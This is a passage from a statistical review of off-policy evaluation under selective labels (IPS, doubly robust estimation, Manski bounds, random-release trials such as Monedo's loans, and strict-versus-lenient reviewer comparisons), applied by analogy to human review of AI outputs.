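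Another remedy deals with luck in the number of releases. If the lottery had released 25 rejected outputs, 10 of them fine, IPS would have estimated 100 good outputs among the rejections, even though the share of good ones was still 40%. Self-normalised IPS (SNIPS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Σ (OᵢYᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ (Oᵢ/pᵢ)

Applying this to all 1,000 outputs at once lowers the standard error only from 2.7 to 2.6 points. Applying it within the rejected group gives an estimate of 40% (8/20) of the 200 outputs, or 80 again, with a standard error of 2.1 points.

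Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, explain why. They study an estimate that measures each outcome from a baseline β:

β + (1/n) Σ (Oᵢ/pᵢ)(Yᵢ − β)

This has the right expected value for any fixed β, so the developer can choose β to minimise the noise. Jeunen and Gupta prove that in large samples SNIPS is equivalent to setting β to the overall average, which is 0.78 here. The best value is Cov(w, wY)/Var(w), where w is the weight O/p. In the example this is 0.40, the share of good outputs among the rejections, because all the uncertainty is about the rejections. Estimating β from the same data introduces a small bias, and Jeunen and Gupta still consider SNIPS a sound default for very small samples.

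The doubly robust estimator replaces the single baseline with a separate prediction for each case. A model m predicts each output's chance of being fine from its recorded features X, and the released cases correct the predictions:

(1/n) Σ [m(Xᵢ) + (Oᵢ/pᵢ)(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))]

The table shows the results for three models that make different predictions about the rejected outputs.

| Prediction for the rejected outputs | Estimate from the model alone | Doubly robust estimate | Standard error (points) |
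|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% for all, the rate among approved outputs | 87.5% | 78% | 2.9 |
| 40% for all | 78% | 78% | 2.1 |
| 80% for each good one, 20% for each bad one | 78.8% | 78% | 0.8 |

A bad model does not bias the estimate but can make it noisier than plain IPS. A model that can distinguish good rejected outputs from bad ones greatly reduces the noise.

If the propensities are wrong as well, some bias returns. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) shows that this bias is the average of Δ × δ, where Δ is the model's error and δ is 1 minus the ratio of the true propensity to the assumed one. Suppose the model's predictions are 10 points too high, and the lottery releases 8% of rejections when the developer believes it releases 10%. Then δ is 0.2, and the bias for those cases is 10 × 0.2 = 2 points. The model alone would be wrong by 10 points,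 and IPS alone would be wrong by 8 if the true rate is 40%.

Doubly robust estimation doesn't always show its theoretical advantage in practice. Egg (2025) reports in *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* that the payments company's doubly robust estimates had almost no correlation with live test results, while its IPS and SNIPS estimates had a correlation above 0.8. Egg suspects that a poor outcome model was the cause.

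### When some kinds of item are never released

Without the lottery, the 200 rejections are permanent. Their propensity is zero, so positivity fails. No released output can represent them, and 1/p is undefined. But the software may not report an error, because the formulas sum only over released cases. IPS gives 700/1,000 = 70%, and SNIPS gives 700/800 = 87.5%. If the developer makes a seemingly harmless change of units, scoring a good output as 0 and a bad one as −1, IPS gives −100/1,000, which corresponds to 90% good outputs.

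Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that in this situation IPS misses exactly the value of the actions the old system never took. In effect it scores each of them as zero, so the estimate depends on where zero falls on the scoring scale. If zero is the best possible score, a new policy can look better just because it takes untried actions more often. Neither clipping nor unlimited data from the same system helps, because the problem is bias, not noise. SNIPS has a related weakness. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that training can raise a policy's SNIPS score by moving it towards actions with no data, which shrinks the sum of weights in the denominator.

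What the data do support is a range. If q is the unknown share of good outputs among the rejections, the overall share is

0.70 + 0.20q

and q can be anything from 0 to 1, so the answer lies between 70% and 90%. The width of the range is the rejected share. Economists call such limits Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. They say that a quantity is partially identified when, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it, the observed data are compatible with more than one value of it. The textbook adds that the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful.

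A million outputs with the same rejection rate would still give a range of 70% to 90%. The lottery gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 74% to 82% from only 20 extra releases, and more releases would narrow it.

Without releases, only an assumption can narrow the bounds. The developer might assume that rejected outputs are no better on average than approved ones, but this lowers the upper limit only to 87.5%. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) first estimates the part of the answer that comes from cases with a positive propensity. It then bounds the rest by using L, the same limit that Valdrighi and colleagues use in training, to cap how much outcomes can differ between similar cases. An analyst can vary L to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

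Some randomness in a process doesn't guarantee positivity for every question. In 2022, the AAAI artificial intelligence conference randomised part of its assignment of 8,450 papers to 3,145 referees, to stop referees from colluding with authors. The software capped the chance of any particular pairing at 52%. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) used the results to estimate how expert the referees would have been under other assignment rules. Those rules would have made so many pairings that had no chance of occurring in 2022 that the Manski bounds were uninformative. The researchers got narrower bounds by assuming that a referee who matches a paper better on every recorded measure is at least as expert on it. This assumption held for 76% of the observed pairs of assignments it covers. That is decent support, but it comes only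 from assignments the conference made.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared several ways of training a new policy on such data, using image-classification and credit-card fraud datasets in which they had set the probability of some actions to zero. Forbidding every action that had no data worked poorly, probably because the best action was often among those forbidden. Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions worked well until the researchers hid some of the model's input features. The doubly robust estimator had the same weakness, because it relies entirely on the model's predictions where nothing is ever released. The researchers recommend limiting how often the new policy may take actions that have no data, which worked well on both datasets and needs no outcome model.

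This recommendation keeps the new system close to the old reviewers' decisions, including their mistakes, which is a drawback for a company that wants to find wrong rejections. Another approach, which *DOLCE* (2025) describes as changing the policy under evaluation so that it stays within the data, has the same drawback. A shop could estimate the effect of being somewhat more lenient with kinds of refunds it sometimes approves, but it would learn nothing about the kinds it never approves.

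Sachdeva and colleagues also give a simple check for missing data. If the propensities are correct, the average weight over all cases equals, in expectation, 1 minus the share of the new policy's decisions that have no data. In the example with permanent rejections, a policy that releases everything has an average weight of 800/1,000 = 0.8, which matches the 20% of its decisions that have no data.

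### Designed and estimated propensities

The lottery's 10% is a designed propensity, which the developer knows because the developer's own program sets it. Schnabel and colleagues contrast this with settings where people help to decide what gets observed, as when users choose which films to rate. The analyst then has to estimate the propensities from behaviour. If the estimates p̂ᵢ are wrong, the expected error of IPS is

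(1/n) Σ Yᵢ(pᵢ/p̂ᵢ − 1)

An estimate that is half the true propensity makes a good case count double.

Estimating propensities can work when the records include whatever determines who or what gets observed. In the film simulation, weighting by rough estimates was never worse than using no weights. But the estimation method relied on a small random sample of ratings, so some exposure still had to be assigned deliberately. A logistic regression on recorded features doesn't need such a sample, but it requires that nothing unrecorded affects both exposure and rating. Developers often use cruder estimates. Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025), in *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders*, criticise a widely used formula that derives an item's propensity from its number of past interactions. The formula can produce "probabilities" above 1, and it penalises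 popular items too heavily.

Human reviewers create a harder problem when they use information that the log omits. Recall the 100 refund claims that look identical in the log. Of these, 60 are justified, and reviewers who have heard the phone calls approve 45 of the justified claims and 5 of the others. An analyst who sees only the log estimates a propensity of 50/100 = 0.5 for every claim. IPS then gives

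(45/0.5)/100 = 90%

which is the same wrong answer as using no weights. The true propensities are 45/60 = 0.75 for justified claims and 5/40 = 0.125 for unjustified ones. Using 0.75 for the 45 approved justified claims would give the correct 60%, but nobody can calculate it without already knowing which rejected claims were justified.

The doubly robust estimator also gives 90%, because its outcome model learns from the same approved claims. The check on the average weight doesn't reveal the problem either, because the 50 approved claims have a weight of 2 each, so the average over 100 claims is exactly 1. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) proves that this always happens when an analyst estimates propensities from the frequencies in the log and ignores a hidden factor.

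In their example, a system chooses between two items to recommend. One pleases 70% of all users, and the other pleases everyone in a niche group and nobody else. Suppose half of users belong to the niche, and the old system, which can recognise them, shows them the niche item 90% of the time and shows it to other users 10% of the time. Then 90% of the people who see the niche item like it. An analyst whose log doesn't record group membership would conclude that the niche item is the better one to show everybody, although it would please only 50% of users. More data of the same kind would make the analyst more confident in this wrong conclusion.

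A lottery avoids the problem if it comes after the reviewer's decision. In the refund example, the reviewers reject 50 claims, 15 of them justified. A lottery that pays out 10% of rejections would release 1.5 justified claims on average, which count as 15 when each is given a weight of 10. Adding the 45 approved claims gives the correct total of 60. The analyst doesn't need to know what the reviewers heard on the phone, because every rejected claim has the same chance of release. This fails if staff can cancel releases that worry them, because the real propensities then depend on unrecorded judgements again.

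Estimating a propensity helps in one case even when the true value is known. If the lottery releases 25 of 200 rejected outputs, an analyst can use the actual rate of 12.5% instead of the designed 10%. This is equivalent to self-normalising within the rejected group, so it removes the same noise. Schnabel and colleagues likewise found that estimated propensities sometimes gave more accurate results than the true ones.

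### Choosing which rejections to release

The simplest rule gives every rejected item the same chance of release. In the 1,000-output example, a 10% chance releases 12 bad outputs on average and gives a standard error of 2.7 points with plain IPS. A 50% chance lowers the standard error to 0.9 points but releases 60 bad outputs, and a 1% chance releases about one bad output but raises the standard error to 8.9 points. Releasing 12 bad outputs may be acceptable if they are draft replies to customers, but even one would be too many if it were an agent's request to delete a database. Khan and colleagues also note that giving every action a chance can be unethical or too expensive in high-stakes decisions. For those actions, the developer has to accept bounds instead of a point estimate.

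When a system chooses among several options, the equivalent rule is called epsilon-greedy. It usually picks the option with the highest estimated value and explores at random with a small probability ε. The literature review *Scalable and Interpretable Contextual Bandits* (2025) attributes the rule's continued popularity, despite its theoretical limitations, to its simplicity and low computing requirements. *PinDCO* (2026) describes an advertising system that uses it to choose between n versions of an ad. The system picks the best-scoring version with probability 1 − ε and each of the others with probability ε/(n − 1), so the propensities are easy to record.

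A developer can release fewer bad outputs by exploring mainly near the decision boundary, where the model's predictions are least certain and mistaken rejections are likely to be more common. Suppose 100 of the 200 rejected outputs score just below the threshold and 60 of them are fine, while the other 100 score far below it and only 20 are fine. The table compares three lotteries that each release 20 outputs on average.

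| Chance of release, near / far from the boundary | Expected bad releases | What the developer can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 12 | 78%, standard error 2.7 points |
| 20% / 0% | 8 | A range of 76% to 86%, plus sampling error |
| 18% / 2% | 8.8 | 78%, standard error 3.5 points |

Exploring only near the boundary avoids four bad releases, but positivity fails for the low-scoring outputs, and the developer will never find the 20 wrong rejections among them. Keeping a 2% chance of release for these outputs adds less than one bad release on average and allows an estimate for all 1,000 outputs, though a noisier one. *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) also finds that unrestricted exploration can lead to greater losses than exploration within limits. A follow-up, *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025), adds an option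 between release and rejection that has smaller potential losses and gives noisy information about the true outcome. In AI oversight, running an agent's action in a test copy of the software might serve this purpose.

Thompson sampling adjusts the amount of exploration to the evidence. *What you reward is what you learn* (2026) describes the method for yes-or-no outcomes. The system keeps two numbers for each option, α and β, and draws a random value from the Beta(α, β) distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is. It takes the option with the highest draw, then adds 1 to α after a success or to β after a failure. To decide whether to release an output, the system could check whether the draw exceeds the approval threshold, say 50%. If α and β both start at 1, a kind of output with 8 good and 12 bad releases has the distribution Beta(9, 13), and the chance of release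 is 19%. After 80 good and 120 bad releases, the chance is about 0.2%.

This limits the harm, because the system stops releasing outputs once there is good evidence that they are bad. But the weights grow from about 5 to about 400, so the later data are of little use for evaluating a different policy. The system will also be slow to detect any improvement in the outputs after a model update.

Methods based on upper confidence bounds release an item whenever the top of its plausible range exceeds the threshold. With 8 good outputs out of 20, the top of a 95% interval is about 61%, so the system releases every output of that kind. With 80 out of 200, the top is about 47%, so it releases none. These methods find good options efficiently, and standard versions slowly widen the range of neglected options so that they eventually get another try. But at any moment each propensity is either 0 or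 1, so IPS can't correct for the outputs the system didn't release.

*Exploratory creative pre-ranking* (2026) measures how much the random draw in Thompson sampling reduces immediate performance. In a replay of advertising data, ranking ads by their average estimated success gave a lift of 9.51%, and ranking them by a random draw gave 8.14%. The 1.37-point difference includes the loss from exploring but none of the benefit, because the replay used fixed data and the system couldn't learn from the extra ads it tried.

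Whatever the rule, the system has to log the probability it used at the time of each decision. Under Thompson sampling, this probability changes with every new outcome, and the program can make a draw without calculating it, so developers have to add that calculation. Adyen's logs had no action probabilities, and Egg's team could recover them only for the traffic that an epsilon-greedy rule had sent to random options. That was enough to use IPS, but the weights were large, and Egg reports that the noise mostly disappeared only at around a million transactions. Few companies have a million reviewed AI actions of one kind, so a team that forgets to log its probabilities may not have enough data to compensate.

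## Trials in which rejected or unseen items were released at random

Propensity weights and outcome models both rest on assumptions that a developer can't confirm from the log. The developer can test these assumptions by releasing some items at random, regardless of how they were judged. The sample then contains good and bad items in their true proportions, including items that an earlier decision would have blocked, and the developer can score any model on it without weights.

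Few organisations release rejected or unseen items at random, because doing so means approving things they expect to go wrong. The main evidence comes from lending and recommender systems, and it applies to AI oversight only by analogy.

### Monedo's randomly approved loans

Monedo, a financial technology company, made small loans to consumers in Spain. Kozodoi and colleagues, three of whom worked there at the time, analysed 59,593 applications from 2013 to 2019. Monedo used a scorecard to accept 39,579 applicants and reject 18,047. It lent to the remaining 1,967 without scoring them, to build an unfiltered test set.

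A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. Among the accepted applicants, 39% of loans went bad, compared with 66% in the random sample. With 1,967 loans in the sample, the 66% figure is accurate to within about two percentage points. Random acceptance also led to more bad loans, about 1,300 instead of the roughly 770 expected from the same number of loans to applicants of the usual quality.

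The two rates also give a rough idea of how often the scorecard's rejections were right. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical acceptance rate at 20% to 40%, so their dataset must leave out many rejections. At those acceptance rates, most rejections were correct, since 73% to 84% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. The other 16% to 27% would have repaid.

The researchers used the random loans to evaluate methods for testing scorecards and methods for training them. Their metrics included AUC, the ranking measure from the censoring simulations, and the bad rate among accepted applicants, which is the share of loans that go bad if the lender accepts the 20% to 40% of applicants who look safest. They also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, and a partial AUC limited to thresholds that suit a selective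 lender.

### Testing a scorecard without the missing outcomes

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a scorecard on accepted loans and estimated its performance in four ways, without using the outcomes of the random loans. They then compared each estimate with the scorecard's actual performance on the random loans. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error).

| Method of estimation | Error in AUC | Error in bad rate among accepted (points) |
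|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.123 | 3.6 |
| Accepted loans, reweighted | 0.128 | 3.2 |
| Doubly robust | Not available | 11.7 |
| Bayesian method | 0.011 | 1.3 |

Reweighting the accepted applicants hardly helped, presumably because some kinds of people never got a loan, so no accepted applicants could represent them. The doubly robust method can't estimate AUC, because AUC depends on comparisons between loans. Its outcome model also had to predict results for all the rejected applicants from 2,409 features.

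The Bayesian method fills in the missing outcomes many times over:

1. Combine accepted and rejected applicants from the same period into one test set, in the proportions in which they occurred.
2. Give each rejected applicant a probability of default, such as the score from the scorecard already in use.
3. Draw a random outcome for each rejected applicant using that probability, and keep the real outcomes of the accepted ones.
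4. Calculate the metric on the whole set.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until the average result stops changing.

A rejected applicant with a 70% chance of default counts as bad in about 70% of the draws. For a simple average, such as the overall bad rate, this gives the same answer as averaging the model's predictions directly. The draws are useful for metrics like AUC, which require a definite outcome for every case.

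The method improves the estimate because it tests the scorecard on the full range of applicants, using old scores as a usable guess about those who didn't get a loan. It adds no new facts about rejected applicants, so if the old scorecard is wrong about a whole group, the estimate will contain the same mistake. In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues deliberately added errors to the probabilities by flipping some labels and shifting the general level. The estimates got worse but were still better than those from accepted loans alone.

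Testing on accepted cases can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, trained a set of models with different settings and ranked them twice, by AUC on accepted loans and by AUC on an unfiltered sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.013, so the usual test on accepted loans was almost no help in picking the best model. But all the models used the same algorithm, and if they were nearly equal in quality, chance alone would have determined much of their order.

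### Training on rejected applicants

The second experiment compared methods of reject inference, the attempt to use rejected applicants in training. The researchers scored every resulting model on the random loans.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Label all of them bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Model selection and default jointly (bivariate probit) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
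| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label them by an outside credit rating | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Label them bad if the predicted risk exceeds 50% | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Apply a two-step Heckman correction | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Label them at random, at the default rate expected for their risk band | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweight the accepted applicants to resemble all applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

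Labelling every rejected applicant as bad did worst, even though roughly three-quarters or more of those labels were correct by the estimate above. This is probably because the errors were systematic. The old scorecard was used to reject applicants based on their recorded features, so a model that treats each rejection as a default learns to reproduce the scorecard's decisions, including its mistakes. Ignoring the rejected applicants worked much better and takes no extra work.

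Most of the other methods made little difference. The figure for reweighting is favourable because it comes from the best of ten versions. Four of the ten had a lower AUC than an unweighted model, and six had a higher bad rate among accepted applicants.

The most successful method, which Kozodoi and colleagues call bias-aware self-learning, labels only a few rejected applicants at a time:

1. Train an algorithm to recognise what accepted applicants look like, and use it to drop rejected applicants who are too different for a model to judge. The method can also drop those so similar that they would add little.
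2. Draw a random sample of the remaining rejected applicants, 30% in the version used for Monedo.
3. Train a simple model (a logistic regression) on the labelled loans and use it to score the sample.
4. Label the safest-looking 1% as good and the riskiest-looking 2% as bad. The second share is larger because rejected applicants default more often.
5. Add these cases to the training data and train a more powerful model on the result.
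6. Test that model with the Bayesian method. Repeat from the second step for up to five rounds, stop when the score no longer improves, and keep the best model.

The simple model does the labelling because its probabilities are better calibrated and it is less likely to overfit the accepted loans. If applied to all 18,047 rejections, these settings would label only about 160 in the first round. This caution seems to matter, since ordinary self-learning, without the extra steps, had a bad rate of 23.9% among accepted applicants, the same as ignoring the rejections. Filtering alone lowered this to 23.1%, although the chosen setting removed only the 1% of rejected applicants least like the accepted ones.

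A simulation supports the same conclusion. Methods that labelled every rejected applicant made the training data look just like the full population, but the wrong labels often reduced accuracy more than the better coverage improved it. The best self-learning models used 3% to 9% of the rejections, depending on the metric. In the main version of the simulation, self-learning recovered 22% to 36% of the performance lost to selection, even though it reduced the measured difference between the training data and the population by less than 4%.

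### Why better evaluation paid more

Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated the effect on profit, using typical American figures for small loans rather than Monedo's own accounts. A loan averages $375 at 17.33% interest, and they assume that the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. Each percentage point off the bad rate is then worth

$375 × 1.1733 × 0.5 × 0.01 = $2.20 per loan

Self-learning lowers the bad rate by 1.35 points compared with reweighting, a gain of $2.97 per loan according to the paper. Compared with ignoring rejections, it lowers the bad rate by 1.77 points, a gain of about $3.89 per loan.

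For the Bayesian method, the researchers imagined a lender that uses the estimated bad rate to decide what share of applicants to accept, from 10% to 50%. They put the gain at $29.27 per loan, which is inconsistent with their statement that the method adds at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. Both figures are several times the gain from better training.

The two scenarios aren't strictly comparable, since only the second lets the lender change how many people it accepts. But lenders do make that choice in practice, and a lender that trusts a misleading test can get it badly wrong. In the simulation, a test on accepted loans predicted a bad rate of about 1% among accepted applicants when the true rate was 21%.

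### When staff override the scorecard

Monedo approved loans automatically, so its staff rarely acted on information outside the recorded features, whereas human reviewers of AI outputs often do. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated the use of such information by generating applicants with three features and giving the scorecard only two of them. In each round, simulated staff used the third feature to override a set share of the scorecard's decisions.

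The Heckman model performed very poorly when staff overrode few of the scorecard's decisions. It jointly estimates two equations, one for who gets a loan and one for who defaults. When an accurate scorecard makes nearly all the decisions, the two are so closely related that the model cannot easily separate them. More overrides weaken that relation, and the Heckman model outperformed self-learning once staff overrode more than 20% of decisions (25% according to the paper's discussion section). Self-learning still outperformed a model trained only on accepted loans at every level of overriding.

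Hidden information also made the Bayesian estimates less accurate, because the old scores no longer explained who was missing from the data. The Bayesian estimates were still much closer to the truth than estimates from accepted loans. Doubly robust estimates of the bad rate were off by more than 10 points on average.

If a person decides every case, as in most reviews of AI agents' proposals, the share of decisions made with unrecorded information could easily exceed 20%. This is a weak reason to try a Heckman-type model on review data. The simulated features follow bell curves, which probably fit the model's assumptions better than logs of text and tool calls would. On Monedo's real data, the model's standard version for yes-or-no outcomes did much worse than ignoring the rejected applicants.

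### Earlier studies by Banasik and Crook

John Banasik and Jonathan Crook ran the best-known earlier tests with unfiltered loan data, in a series of papers from 2003 to 2007. According to Kozodoi and colleagues, Banasik and Crook found that tests on accepted applicants gave a misleading picture of accuracy, and the Monedo study later found the same. They also tried to improve training with Heckman models, reweighting and a combination of the two, but the 2019 paper counts their work among the studies that found little evidence that reject inference helps.

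The results can be reconciled. Banasik and Crook had about 30 features per applicant, while Monedo had 2,409. When Kozodoi and colleagues repeated their experiments with fewer features, the gains shrank; the largest gains came with more than 2,000 features. Even on Monedo's full data, the Heckman and reweighting methods that Banasik and Crook had tried added less than 0.01 to AUC.

Crook and Banasik found in 2004 that reweighting helped less when a lender accepted more applicants. In the later simulation, self-learning improved the scorecard only at acceptance rates below about 20%, in a population where 30% of applicants were good. A company whose reviewers approve most of an AI system's outputs is missing fewer outcomes, so it can expect these methods to help less.

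### Recommendations shown at random

Recommender systems can run similar trials more easily, because recommending a poor song or video does little harm. Three public datasets combine ordinary feedback with feedback on randomly chosen items.

| Dataset | Ordinary feedback | Random feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo R3 | 15,400 users gave 311,704 ratings to songs they chose | 5,400 users each rated 10 random songs |
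| Coat | 290 people in a simulated shop each rated 24 coats they had looked at | The same people each rated 16 random coats |
| KuaiRand | Users of the Kuaishou video app reacted to their normal feeds | Kuaishou inserted random videos into the feeds for two weeks |

In Yahoo R3 and Coat, people rated random items at researchers' request, which resembles a second review. The KuaiRand dataset is closer to random release. *KuaiRand* (2022) reports that the company inserted random videos millions of times without telling users and recorded 12 kinds of reaction, such as clicks and viewing time.

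Schnabel and colleagues, who created Coat, reported early gains from inverse propensity scoring (IPS). On the random ratings in Yahoo R3, IPS reduced the mean squared error of predictions from 1.891 to 0.989. On Coat, it reduced the error from 1.202 to 1.093.

The Yahoo result depended on some random data. To estimate how likely a rating of r stars was to be visible, the researchers used

P(visible | r stars) = P(r stars | visible) × P(visible) / P(r stars)

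The ordinary log provides the first two quantities on the right, but not the last one, which is the share of r-star ratings among all possible ratings. Schnabel and colleagues estimated that share from 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700 of them. Suppose that five-star ratings make up 20% of the ordinary log but 5% of the random sample. A five-star rating is then four times as likely to be visible as the average rating, and IPS reduces its weight accordingly. For Coat, the researchers estimated propensities from recorded features of the shoppers and the coats, without using any random ratings.

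A model can also reduce its squared error by getting the general level of ratings right. People give higher ratings to songs they chose than to random ones, so predicting lower ratings can reduce the error a lot without making the model any better at telling which song a user would prefer. Recent studies mostly measure ranking instead, and in them the gains from IPS look much smaller.

Zhang, Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems*, tested about 20 corrections without giving any of them random data. On Coat's random ratings, AUC was 0.762 with no correction and 0.758 with IPS. On KuaiRec, a dataset that covers nearly every pairing of 1,411 users with 3,327 videos, AUC was 0.835 with no correction and 0.836 with IPS. Some doubly robust methods did slightly better, reaching 0.770 on Coat.

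The new method resembles Heckman's. It allows the unrecorded causes of exposure and of preference to be correlated, and it estimates the correlation from the log. It reached 0.775 on Coat and 0.854 on KuaiRec. In a test with partly simulated data and a correlation of 0.6, the squared error was 3.61 with no correction, 3.41 with IPS and 1.52 with the new method. With no correlation, IPS did slightly better than the new method. Correlated unrecorded causes may therefore be one reason why IPS achieves so little on real data, and human reviewers create the same situation.

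*ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared corrections on all three datasets that include random feedback. The table shows a version of AUC for each method on randomly shown items. The last three methods also trained on a separate portion of the random feedback.

| Method | Coat | Yahoo R3 | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.665 | 0.646 | 0.562 |
| IPS | 0.674 | 0.644 | 0.542 |
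| Doubly robust | 0.684 | 0.645 | 0.466 |
| KD-label | 0.668 | 0.661 | 0.601 |
| InterD | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.625 |
| ConAlign | 0.686 | 0.684 | 0.637 |

IPS helped a little on Coat, made no real difference on Yahoo R3 and hurt performance on KuaiRand, where the doubly robust method did worse than guessing. Training on some random feedback was more reliable on the two larger datasets, though one such method, CausE, also did worse than the uncorrected model on KuaiRand. The researchers were promoting their own system and may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals, but this matters less when comparing IPS with no correction, since neither was theirs.

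KD-label trains one model on the random feedback and uses its predictions to guide another. ConAlign trains one network on the ordinary log and a second on random feedback, with the second building on what the first has learned. During training, it pulls the second network towards the first on cases that the first predicts better. Without this pull, the second network did almost as well on random items in Yahoo R3 (0.683), but its score on ordinary items fell from 0.654 to 0.629. A small random sample therefore works better alongside the ordinary log than in place of it.

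Kuaishou now inserts random videos as a permanent practice, at a low rate the paper doesn't disclose. In a live test on 10% of users, ConAlign increased the number of daily users by 0.07% and completed plays by 0.28%, with no clear change in viewing time. These figures compare the new model with the old one and don't include the attention lost to the random videos.

Gains can be harder to interpret in studies without random feedback. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, found that IPS improved recommendations, but they simulated the exposure and also used propensity weights to score the results. Onishi and colleagues found that a gentler propensity formula more than tripled the share of a film catalogue that their system recommended, with no loss of accuracy. However, they measured accuracy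 on ordinary logs, which can't show whether users would have liked the additional films.

### What carries over to human review

The case for an unfiltered test set carries over most directly, because it depends on how the sample is collected, not on what it contains. Monedo could skip its scorecard for 1,967 applicants and score them afterwards. A company can't do the same with a human reviewer, so it has to pick items for random release after the reviewer has decided, as in the refund example. It then has both the judgement and the outcome for each released item, and can count how many of those rejections were wrong.

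The warning against treating rejections as confirmed failures also applies to human review, but labels from careful reviewers should do less damage than Monedo's did. Monedo's scorecard rejections contained no information beyond the applicants' recorded features. A human rejection often contains more, for example when a reviewer notices a false statement in a draft reply. Careful reviewers' labels may also be useful as records of their judgement.

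The company could adapt the Bayesian method if it keeps its rejected items and can assign a probability to each, perhaps from a second review or from reviewers' stated confidence. None of these studies tested the method on such data, and reviewers' confidence may be less reliable than a credit score.

Other differences limit how far the numbers apply. A loan's outcome is clear after some months, but nobody may ever find out whether a chatbot's advice was good. Thousands of users can react to the same video, while an AI agent may make a particular proposal only once, so a developer has to group proposals by type before estimating anything. A bad video wastes a few seconds and a small loan has a known maximum loss, but for an agent's request to delete records or send confidential files, there may be no release probability low enough to make a trial acceptable.

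## Comparisons between strict and lenient decision-makers

Random release is the stronger design, but a company that can't use it can still compare reviewers who approve claims at different rates. If the company assigns cases at random, strict and lenient reviewers receive the same mix. Some claims that a strict reviewer rejects will then resemble claims that a lenient reviewer approved, whose outcomes the company can observe. Researchers have applied this method mostly to bail judges, so applying it to AI oversight relies on analogy.

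### One queue, two reviewers

Suppose a shop's software assigns refund claims at random to two reviewers, with these results:

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved and justified | 720 | 600 |
| Approved and unjustified | 180 | 100 |
| Rejected, outcome unknown | 100 | 300 |

The strict reviewer's log is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 300 wrong rejections. The lenient reviewer's log shows that at least 720 of 1,000 such claims are justified. The strict reviewer received about as many justified claims but approved only 600 of them, so at least about 120 of the 300 rejections were wrong. If the 100 claims that the lenient reviewer rejected were also all justified, the number would be about 220. The comparison therefore narrows the range from 0–300 to about 120–220 without any extra releases. Chance differences between the caseloads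 give each limit a standard error of about 20 claims.

Lakkaraju and co-authors introduced a technique called contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem*, which uses the same kind of data to compare a model with human decision-makers. To find out whether a model would do better than the strict reviewer, the shop would take these steps:

1. Find the most lenient reviewer and take the 900 claims that this reviewer approved, all of which have outcomes.
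2. Have the model score each of the 900 for risk.
3. Choose an approval rate to test, in this case the strict reviewer's 70%.
4. Discard the riskiest claims until 700 remain. The lenient reviewer already rejected 100, so the model has to discard only 200.
5. Divide the number of unjustified claims among the 700 by the full caseload of 1,000.
6. Compare the result with the same figure for the strict reviewer.

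If 120 of the 200 discarded claims were unjustified, 60 unjustified claims remain, a failure rate of 6%. The strict reviewer's rate is 10%, so the model would prevent 40 more bad refunds with the same number of rejections. It would also reject fewer justified claims, between 80 and 180.

Contraction needs no guesses about missing outcomes because it only removes claims from a set in which every outcome is known. For the same reason, it can't test an approval rate above 90%. It also measures the lenient reviewer and the model working in sequence. A model working alone might approve some of the 100 claims that the lenient reviewer rejected, and nobody knows how those would have turned out.

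### What the comparison assumes

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and formalize the design. They treat the assigned reviewer as an instrumental variable, a variable that affects the decision but has no other link to the outcome. This requires two conditions. First, reviewers must differ in how readily they approve the same kind of claim. Second, among claims with the same recorded features, assignment must be unrelated to whether a claim is justified and to anything the log omits. Random assignment guarantees the second condition.

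Chen and colleagues also prove when such data give an exact answer instead of a range. For two reviewers whose claims all look alike in the log, their formula for the share of justified claims is

(J_L − J_S) / (A_L − A_S)

where A is a reviewer's approval rate, J is the share of the caseload that the reviewer approved and that proved justified, and L and S stand for lenient and strict. In the example, this gives (0.72 − 0.60)/(0.90 − 0.70) = 60%. That can't be right, since at least 72% of the claims are justified. The formula works only if the difference in leniency is unrelated to a claim's chance of being justified, whereas a lenient reviewer's extra approvals tend to be doubtful claims. Chen and colleagues consider this condition too strong for most uses and derive bounds for when it fails. In the example, the bounds are 72% and 82%.

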